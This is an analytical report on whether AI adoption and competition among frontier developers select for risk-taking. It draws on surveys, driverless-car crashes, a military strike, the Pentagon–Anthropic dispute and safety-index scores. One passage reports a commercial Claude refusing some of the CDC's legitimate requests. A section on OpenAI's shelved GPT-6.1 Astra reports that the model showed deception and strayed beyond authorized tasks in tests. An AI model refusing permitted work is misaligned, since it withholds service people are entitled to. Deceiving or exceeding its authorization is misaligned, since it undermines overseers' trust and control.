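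Most people probably saw generative AI as adding uncertainty. *What Needs Attention?* (Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 238 software developers at GitHub and Microsoft in early 2024. For developers who were one standard deviation more tolerant of risk, the intention to use generative AI was 0.20 standard deviations stronger. Trust in the tools had more than twice that effect (0.49). Intentions only partly predicted use, so the implied effect of risk tolerance on use is about 0.11.

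Even that figure may be too high, because the survey measured attitudes to risk in using technology. Someone who likes trying unproven software will naturally intend to try AI, but may still be careful with money or other people's safety. Early users can also take little risk when they use AI. One respondent, a developer, kept it out of production code and wrote, "I just use it for side projects or little scripts".

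Worry about AI's effects on society may matter more than risk tolerance in determining who uses AI early. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed British surveys of about 9,200 people from 2023 and 2024. About 21% of men and 16% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. Among people who worried about its effects on mental health, the gap between men and women widened to 17 percentage points. An index of worries about mental health, the environment, privacy and jobs helped predict who used AI, more so for women than for men.

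These worries are largely about harm to others. If they keep people from using AI, the people who care most about such harm will be underrepresented among the first users, even if those users are no fonder of risk than non-users. But the surveys did not follow the same people over time, so people may instead worry less once they have used AI.

Beliefs about AI's dangers are also hard to separate from risk tolerance. Northeastern Global News (2026) described a survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians in which women saw AI as riskier than men did. According to NDTV, the researchers linked this partly to women's greater risk aversion, which they measured with lottery questions. People who dislike gambles may therefore also judge AI to be more dangerous.

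An experiment gives firmer evidence that beliefs affect adoption. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,000 British and American managers to watch one of several videos. Those who saw one about AI displacing workers became less willing to adopt and promote AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Differences in temperament can't explain this result because the videos were assigned at random. However, the study measured intentions, not actual adoption, and some managers may have been thinking of their own jobs.

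Many workers don't decide for themselves whether to use AI. In a survey of 18,000 Danish workers, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024) found that the main barriers to using ChatGPT were employers' restrictions and a perceived need for training. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that most Danish employers in the occupations it covered had come to encourage chatbot use, which raised use and narrowed the gaps between demographic groups. When an employer provides a tool, its use depends less on the temperament of individual workers and more on that of their managers.

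### Bold firms or capable ones?

Evidence about the people who run firms is less direct. Bai and Ringov (2024), in *Human Values Meet Artificial Intelligence*, found that large American companies with politically conservative chief executives were less likely to adopt AI. They attribute this to conservatives' aversion to change and risk, but political views are a poor measure of risk tolerance. *AI Adoption in Entrepreneurial Firms*, a survey of 324 entrepreneurs, linked adoption to an "entrepreneurial orientation" that combines risk-taking with innovativeness and initiative, so any of the three could explain the link.

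Carnegie Mellon University reports that 13% of more than 2,300 very small American businesses had adopted generative AI by mid-2024, and that those with venture capital were more likely to have done so. Investors who prefer bold founders may therefore also be choosing some of AI's first business customers. But adoption also depends on a firm's ability to profit from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of firms across four countries were using AI, and that these firms tended to be younger and more productive. With so many users, adopting AI no longer shows that a firm is especially willing to take risks.

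The heaviest users don't seem to think AI is safe either. FM magazine's *AI early adopters pull ahead but face rising risk, global survey finds* describes a survey of 1,735 executives. About a quarter worked at companies whose business had been mostly or extensively changed by AI, and 69% of that group called AI a major risk or one of their company's top ten. They may have learned this from experience, or known it beforehand and judged the benefits worth the risk.

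### Agents that send email and spend money

An agent can act on its own mistakes, while a chatbot's mistakes usually do no harm until somebody acts on them. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans, and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune, Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through the accounts the user connects.

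The first users of Dots were therefore people who could afford a more expensive plan, so they were selected for wealth or enthusiasm as much as for boldness. Meta's rival agent, Muse, reached well beyond a small group of enthusiasts. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. That is about 2.6% of the two countries' population, close to the share of adopters that Rogers called innovators.

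The number of accounts is a poor measure of how much risk people are taking. One person may let an agent read a calendar, while another gives it a credit card and ten years of email. The second person also exposes others, since the agent could forward a friend's medical news to the wrong address.

### Defaults for everyone else

Developers improve a product by watching how people use it, so the first users influence what everyone else gets. Stephany and Duszynski note that AI systems develop partly through users' prompts and corrections, and that groups who use them less may have less influence over how the systems change.

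Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before each purchase. 70% of the first users find these requests annoying and turn them off, but only 30% of later users would. A developer that has seen only the first group might turn the requests off for everyone. If 10 million more people join and nobody changes the setting, 7 million of them will have an agent that spends money with less supervision than they would have chosen.

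Developers have a reason to avoid this mistake. Most of their potential customers haven't yet signed up, and a product designed for enthusiasts may put them off. Commercial pressure could therefore make the product more cautious as it spreads. But that pressure comes from customers, so it does little for people who aren't customers, such as the friend whose medical news went astray.

### What willing first users can reveal

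A good argument for letting bold people use a product first is that users who willingly accept the risk can reveal the product's faults while few people are exposed to them.

Suppose that a fault harms one user in 1,000, and that a developer gives the product to 10,000 people before releasing it to 10 million. The fault will harm about ten of the first users, and the chance that it harms none of them is less than one in 20,000. If the developer notices the fault and fixes it before the wider release, about 10,000 later users will avoid harm.

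This works only if the first users run into the same problems as everyone else. If they are skilled enthusiasts who trigger the fault a hundredth as often, the chance that any of them is harmed falls to about 10%, and the developer will probably release the product with the fault still in it. But adventurous users may also push a product harder than anyone else and find its faults sooner. A developer could get the benefits of both groups by recruiting some cautious and inexperienced people to test early versions alongside the enthusiasts.

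Later users also have to learn from what happened to the first ones, and people may not do this well. Barham, Chavas and colleagues (2015), in *Risk, learning, and technology adoption*, found that very few American farmers revised their beliefs the way probability theory prescribes.

A fast release can also expose more people to a fault before anyone notices it. Muse gained its 10 million accounts in about six weeks. A fault that harmed one user in 1,000 over that period would have affected about 10,000 people, while a slower launch might have revealed it after the first few dozen cases.

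### Maven and the strike on Minab

The argument for willing first users fails when the danger falls on other people. For example, armed forces choose which AI systems to adopt, but the people near their targets have no say.

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026. Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

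The cause is still disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began.

If outdated intelligence caused the mistake, it could have happened without AI, though working faster leaves people less time to notice an error. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Fifty teams splitting the targets and working around the clock would each have had 72 minutes per target, although planners may have reviewed many of the targets before the war.

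The strike doesn't show that the people who adopted Maven were unusually tolerant of risk. An officer who approves a target is in little personal danger if the intelligence is wrong, and a military at war has strong reasons to act before its enemy does. Risk that falls on other people and pressure from a rival could be enough to explain why they adopted it.

It is also unclear how much the developers can learn from the strike. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Even a cautious company can't correct its model if it can't find out whether the model contributed to a disaster.

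## How accidents, customers and governments remove companies

Technical bets, optimism and investors' money mainly affect who reaches the frontier. A company that neglects safety may not stay there long, because an accident could ruin it, a regulator could stop it or its customers could leave.

### A race with accidents

In an example made up for this report, two companies race to be the first to complete ten steps. The cautious one moves one step per period and finishes in ten periods. The reckless one moves 1.5 steps per period and would finish in 6⅔. In each period, however, the reckless company has a chance *h* of an accident that disqualifies it, while the cautious company has none. The reckless company wins if it avoids an accident for *t* = 6⅔ periods, so

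chance that it wins = (1 − *h*)ᵗ

If *h* is 10%, the reckless company wins about half the time, but without accidents it would always win. As in the scoring race described earlier, the outcome depends on which of two differences is larger, here the difference in speed or in accidents.

The cautious company does much worse against several reckless rivals. If it faces five and their accidents are independent, at least one of them finishes before it 97% of the time.

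| Chance of an accident per period | One reckless company finishes first | At least one of five finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 97% |
| 20% | 23% | 72% |
| 30% | 9% | 39% |

The cautious company wins half the time against five reckless rivals only if each rival has about a 26% chance of an accident per period. If all five shared a flaw and had their accidents at the same time, they would do no better than a single reckless rival.

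The outcome also depends on when accidents can happen. If they could happen only in the last two periods before the finish, a single reckless company with a 10% risk in each would win 81% of the time.

The example also assumes that an accident harms only the company that causes it. If it harms everyone, removing that company protects nobody. With five reckless companies and a 10% risk per period, the chance of at least one accident before any of them could finish is 97%. Shareholders also could not punish a company for an accident that killed them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

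### Uber's crash in Tempe

Accidents should remove driverless car companies more effectively than they remove companies that develop most other technologies. The cars have accidents early in their development, each accident injures few people, and the cars record what happened.

On March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking and designed its own system to rely on the human operator in an emergency. The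 operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and weak oversight by Arizona. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. This is the trade of safety for speed assumed in the race models. Cruise, a competitor owned mostly by General Motors, used two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019).

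Uber also had reason to know that operators were getting distracted. Its managers seldom checked the videos of operators at work, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

Uber stayed in the industry for more than two years after the crash, whose clearest effect was to make the company more careful. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018, restored Volvo's emergency braking and improved its own software. It told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. Uber then returned to public roads, and sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, only in December 2020. By then the pandemic had cut demand for rides and Uber was losing billions of dollars, so the sale may have had as much to do with its finances as with the crash.

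### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Fortune (2024), the Cruise car's software misclassified the accident as a side collision and began to pull over without detecting that the woman was beneath the wheels. The car dragged her 20 feet, and she survived with serious injuries.

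California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise says this was partly because it had failed to mention the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. A law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show officials the full video but never mentioned the dragging aloud. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the firm found no intentional deception. But the company was paying for the inquiry, and Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford Law School, reports that the lawyers could not interview some staff, partly because of the layoffs that followed the suspension.

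The suspension threatened Cruise far more than a fine. *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise* (Liedtke, 2023) put the possible fine from another California regulator at $1.5 million, a trivial sum for General Motors. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Waymo kept its permits, and at the start of 2026 it ran the largest driverless taxi service in the United States.

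Cruise, the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, left the business, while Waymo, which started charging later, stayed. This looks like selection for caution, but money and technical skill could also explain it. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, six years before Uber set up its self-driving unit, and its owner could pay for years of testing without much revenue. A company with better software has fewer accidents even if it is no more cautious. It is also unclear whether Cruise was careless by nature, since it had used two operators per test car when Uber used one.

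Three companies are also too few to show a pattern. If survival were random, the most cautious company would have been the only survivor a third of the time.

Cruise might have kept its permits if it had described the accident fully. To that extent, regulators were selecting for candour, and candid companies don't always engineer carefully. The suspension was still well targeted, because it stopped Cruise without stopping Waymo.

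### What business customers reward

Companies that buy AI have reason to prefer a reliable supplier, because an agent that leaks data or deletes files harms the company that uses it. Spencer Penn, whose company sells purchasing software, told the journalist Barbara Booth that firms now choose AI models much as they choose infrastructure and weigh the risk to their reputation, which he said boards care about. This is one vendor's impression and doesn't show that customers pay more for caution.

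Anthropic's early success with the US government is somewhat better evidence. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Fortune (2026) reports that until February 2026, Anthropic was the only large commercial AI developer whose models the Pentagon had approved for use. Throughout, Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits did not stop Anthropic from winning a demanding customer, but the Pentagon may have chosen Claude for its security and performance and merely tolerated the limits.

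Reliability and caution can also conflict. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Such refusals might protect the public from a dangerous user, but they made Claude less reliable for an agency doing legitimate work on disease. Anthropic helped fix the problem.

Customers favour caution mainly about harms they would suffer themselves, because harm to outsiders is an externality for them too. Suppose a fault in an agent has a 1% chance of costing the buyer $1 million and people outside the company $50 million. Removing the fault is worth up to $10,000 to the buyer, although it would save everyone together $510,000 on average.

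### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon later tried to cut off much of Anthropic's business. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

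At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" Anthropic's concerns. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

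Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic's business with other customers, whereas a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally takes only its own business elsewhere. More than 100 customers contacted Anthropic with questions and fears, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of the Pentagon agreement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, assured customers that the formal designation did not affect the vast majority of them.

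The Pentagon found other suppliers. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that agreed to provide AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms*, which doesn't count Oracle, concluded that any AI company that limits military use will be replaced by one that doesn't.

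The Pentagon may have objected to something other than Anthropic's limits. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in February that the Pentagon would respect essentially the same limits if it used OpenAI's technology, according to Fortune. But Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to his own staff.

Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about two designations that Hegseth made under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other opaque AI model.

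On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At a hearing in May, the same two judges had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every developer's models are unpredictable, so this is a weak reason to single out Anthropic.

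Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a stronger case for the Pentagon. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but argues that if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, the military can't be sure the product will be available when needed. A military planner could reasonably want to avoid that uncertainty, even if the supplier's limits are wise.

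Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month.

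If Lin is right, the government was selecting against public criticism. Under the appeals ruling, the limits themselves are a legitimate reason to exclude a supplier. Either way, a developer that sets limits and defends them openly is at a disadvantage. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, so the dispute may also have an incentive effect, making other developers less willing to set limits in public.

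It did not remove Anthropic from the frontier. The Next Web reported in May that the company was worth $900 billion, and in November its model still ranked first. But Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its public share offering that government actions could cost it revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

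### Would removal work after a severe AI accident?

Removal favours caution only under certain conditions, and driverless cars meet them better than advanced AI does.

| Condition | Driverless cars | Severe AI accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents happen before someone wins | Yes, many happen in testing | Doubtful, if the danger grows with capability |
| Careless companies have more of them | Probably | Probably, but they may be too rare to matter |
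| Investigators can identify who was responsible | Usually | Only sometimes |
| A regulator can stop that company alone | Yes | Harder, especially after a model spreads |
| Everyone else survives to benefit | Yes | Not in the worst cases |

If severe accidents are rare, they reduce the share of careless companies only slowly, even when careless companies are much more likely to have one. Suppose half of companies are careless and each has a 2% chance per year of a severe accident that removes it, while each of the others has a 0.2% chance. After five years, about 90% of the careless companies and 99% of the careful ones remain, so the careless share has fallen only from 50% to 48%.

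It is also harder to tell who is at fault. Investigators could replay the last seconds before Uber's crash, but Amodei could not say whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike. If several companies' agents caused an accident together and a regulator couldn't tell whose fault it was, the regulator might stop every developer or none, and neither response would favour the careful ones.

Governments may also be reluctant to lose a frontier developer. Trump's order gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and Lin cites news reports suggesting that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. If officials wanted technology from a company they had publicly called a security risk, they might also hesitate to shut down a reckless developer whose models they needed.

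Smaller accidents meet more of these conditions, because they happen earlier and more often and leave people able to respond. But they would help remove developers prone to severe accidents only if small and severe accidents had similar causes, and if people with the power to act heard about the small ones. Uber's managers had this kind of warning before the crash, when they discovered phone violations.

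## How frontier AI companies compare with the rest

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives its three highest safety scores to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also make the most capable models according to most rankings. This is evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that the race to build advanced AI has put the least careful companies in front. How strong the evidence is depends on what the scores measure and on who was not scored.

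### Two rankings of nine companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it into six areas with 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protections. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using absolute standards and deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

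The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score. The table lists each company's safety score and the capability score of its best model at the safety index's cut-off date and three months later.

| Company | Safety score | Best model by June 3, 2026 | Best model by September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 157.7 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 161.7 | 161.7 |
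| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 154.6 | 157.1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 152.6 | 155.2 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 150.9 | 152.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 153.6 | 156.4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 152.1 | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 149.2 | 155.2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 142.5 | 142.5 |

The rank correlation between safety and capability was 0.90 in June and 0.75 in September, on a scale from −1 (opposite orderings) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Most of the agreement comes from the three companies at the top and Mistral at the bottom. Among the five companies in between, the September correlation is −0.5, although four of them have capability scores too close together to rank with confidence.

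Newer models have not changed the leading group. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The next month, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The pattern is less clear on other measures of capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a March ranking based on people's votes on models' answers. xAI, which failed the safety index a few months later, came second with 1,495 points, ahead of Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. These gaps were tiny, since a 14-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-ranked model about 52% of the time. The safety index also leaves out Moonshot, a Chinese developer whose Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in Epoch's September data, slightly above Google's best model. A low safety score for Moonshot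 would have weakened the pattern.

If safety and capability were unrelated, the same three of nine companies would lead both lists about once in 84 times. But that calculation assumes the companies are independent, whereas former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and three of the other six companies work under the same Chinese rules. The institute attributes the scores of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to those rules rather than to the companies' own initiative. Meta and xAI are more comparable to the leaders because both are American and well funded, but they still scored well below Google DeepMind.

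### What the scores reward

The reviewers worked mostly from what companies had published, so the scores partly measure openness. A company that did excellent safety work in private would score badly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' statements and that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. One of the 37 indicators gives credit for answering the institute's questionnaire. The five companies that answered it took the top five places.

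Openness doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, though. Without the information-sharing grades, the order stays the same except that Alibaba moves just ahead of Z.ai. The next table converts the letter grades into numbers and compares the three leaders with the six followers in each area.

| Area | Average of the three leaders | Average of the other six | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
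| Information sharing | 2.90 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.23 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.33 | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| Current harms | 2.23 | 0.80 | 1.43 |
| Existential safety | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

The gap is fairly small for current harms, which is probably the area that depends least on company documents. The grade combines models' results on outside safety tests with records of real incidents and a few company practices, such as privacy protection. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba. This comparison may be unfair to the leaders, because a company with more users will have more incidents even if each use is equally safe. The gap is smallest for existential safety, but all six followers got an F, the lowest possible grade.

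Money also helps a company score well on the index. Suppose a large company assigns 200 of its 5,000 staff to safety and a small one assigns 20 of its 100. The large company will probably test more, publish more and get a better grade. But the small one is more cautious by the definition used here, because it gives up 20% of its workforce and the large one gives up 4%. The index doesn't adjust for company size. Wealth can't fully explain the scores either, since Meta is one of the richest companies in the world and scored 1.32.

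The reviewers' own opinions may have influenced the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Such a panel might mark every company down, which would leave the ranking intact, or it might favour companies that talk about catastrophe in the same terms as the panel.

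Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models and that users of these models can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral had none.

### Do weaker models need fewer safeguards?

A company whose model can't help anyone build a weapon has little reason to guard against that use. Companies behind the frontier may therefore score lower simply because their models are less dangerous.

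If we compare companies at the same level of capability instead of on the same date, the followers did less for safety than Anthropic. Anthropic got a C+ on the index in December 2025, when its best model scored 150 on Epoch's scale. By June 2026, Alibaba, Meta, xAI and Z.ai had all passed 150, but none of them got more than a D+.

The check is rough, partly because the 2026 edition added a new reviewer and two indicators, on incidents and military use. The risk also changes when a company follows others. It is lower if similar models are already public, but higher if the follower publishes its model's weights.

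An experiment by Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch suggests that models from companies behind the frontier can already be dangerous. They tested GLM 5.3, an open model from Z.ai, on security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. They report that the model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human help. The researchers ran the test offline and could not reproduce the result with Chrome. A few months earlier, Z.ai had received an F for risk assessment.

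### How entry could hide a bias

All nine companies chose to build large models, so they provide no direct evidence about organizations that considered doing so and decided against it. The absence of those organizations from the comparison could even produce the pattern in the first table.

Suppose that ability and caution each follow a bell curve across the organizations that could build AI, and that neither predicts the other. Suppose also that a cautious organization enters only if it is unusually able, perhaps because it would have to be confident of doing the job better than others. In a simple model of this, both traits are measured in standard deviations, and the organizations that enter are the tenth whose ability exceeds their caution by the most.

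Among those that enter, ability and caution are now correlated. If *V* is the share of the variance in the difference that remains after this selection, the correlation is

(1 − *V*) / (1 + *V*)

When a tenth of organizations enter, *V* is 0.17 and the correlation is 0.71. More able entrants therefore tend to be more cautious, and if ability determines whose models are best, the leaders will look more cautious than the followers. But entrants are on average 1.24 standard deviations less cautious than all the organizations that could have entered.

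Careful companies could therefore be in the lead even if entry into the field selected strongly against caution. They could also be in the lead without any such selection, for instance if safety research happens to improve the product, or if companies that are ahead can be more careful, as in the race model where the strongest team is the safest. We can't tell from the scores which of these is true.

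### Low grades for the largest risks

The leaders did poorly on existential safety, the area closest to the original worry. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ and Google DeepMind got a D. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three. They ranked them above the others mainly for their research and support of outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

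These grades may reflect how hard the problem is, so they don't show that the frontier attracts careless companies. If nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, no company can have a convincing plan for doing so. But all three companies have chosen to continue without one.

### Weaker promises to pause

Following the same companies over time avoids some of these problems, because a company's country and founders stay the same. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

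The details are clearest for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge, described above, in February 2026. Under the April 2026 version of its policy, it may justify going ahead partly by comparing its model's capabilities and safeguards with competitors'. If that comparison plays a major role, the decision needs explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission.

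OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response to risks that other developers' models already pose, but only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. The framework still includes a halt to development at the higher of its two danger levels.

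The reviewers were less specific about the other companies, but they judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also retreated. Both companies issued new versions of their frameworks in April 2026 that are broader in some ways. Google DeepMind's gives more attention to misaligned models and risks from using a model inside the company, and Meta's covers loss of control.

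The leaders abandoned more safety commitments than the followers did, as the claim predicts, but most followers had made few. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a safety framework, and xAI's has no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to release decisions. A company that weakens a commitment may still be more careful than one that never made it.

The retreat also looks more like an effect of incentives than of selection. The same companies changed their promises, and at least two of them made their rivals' behaviour a factor in the new rules. Staff changes may have contributed, since OpenAI lost almost half of its long-term safety researchers in 2024.

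Rules that depend on what rivals do can let one careless developer lower everyone's standards, as in Polborn's model. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise would limit this drop if the company applied it strictly.

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint pause. But they would pause only if several well-resourced developers in different countries, including the United States and China, did so at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Neither has defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to lift it.

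It is hard to say how much the weaker promises reduce safety, because a pledge to pause has no effect until a model triggers it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Russell's claim goes further than OpenAI's written conditions, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

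### The model OpenAI held back

The clearest recent case of a frontier company giving up speed for safety came after the index's cut-off date, in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

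OpenAI held the model back while its rivals were close. In October its older flagship, GPT-6 Astra, shared first place on Epoch's index with Claude Opus 5.5, and Mantell and Stewart noted that Google was closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Anthropic took the lead with Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out later that month. It scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra but finished second to Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A company that cared only about being first would have had a strong reason to release the model OpenAI held back.

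But the delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI still had GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same series that Artificial Analysis ranked close behind the leaders in late October. The motive may have been partly commercial, since these faults could have harmed OpenAI's own customers. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that endangered outsiders.

Withholding a model from release also does not reduce the risks of using it inside the company. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its models had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

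This case shows that a close race doesn't always lead a company to release whatever it has. We can't conclude that OpenAI is more careful than its rivals, though, because we don't know how often they have dropped bad models without telling the public.

### Companies controlled by one person

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, Elon Musk controls xAI and Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek. These three companies average 0.81 on the safety index, while the three highest-scoring companies, where control is usually described as more widely shared, average 2.32. One possible explanation is that people who keep sole control of an AI company are unusually optimistic or tolerant of risk. Another is that nobody in such a company can overrule them.

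Sole control is also worrying statistically, because one person's policy can be extreme in either direction, while a group tends to average out its members' views. Extremes are dangerous if a developer can advance the frontier alone but can't stop the others alone. Suppose the least cautious of three developers determines the danger for everyone. If developers' caution follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the least cautious is on average 0.85 below the mean. If sole control doubles the standard deviation, the average gap grows to 1.69. The counterargument is that if the usual policies are leading to disaster, more variety at least gives someone a chance of finding a better one.

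The scores are weak evidence that sole control makes companies less careful. The other three followers, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, average 0.69, slightly below the three companies controlled by one person, so shared control, if they have it, has not made them more careful. The large gap may therefore reflect the difference between leaders and followers rather than whether control is shared. Google is also an awkward example of shared control, since its two founders have long held most of the votes in its parent company.

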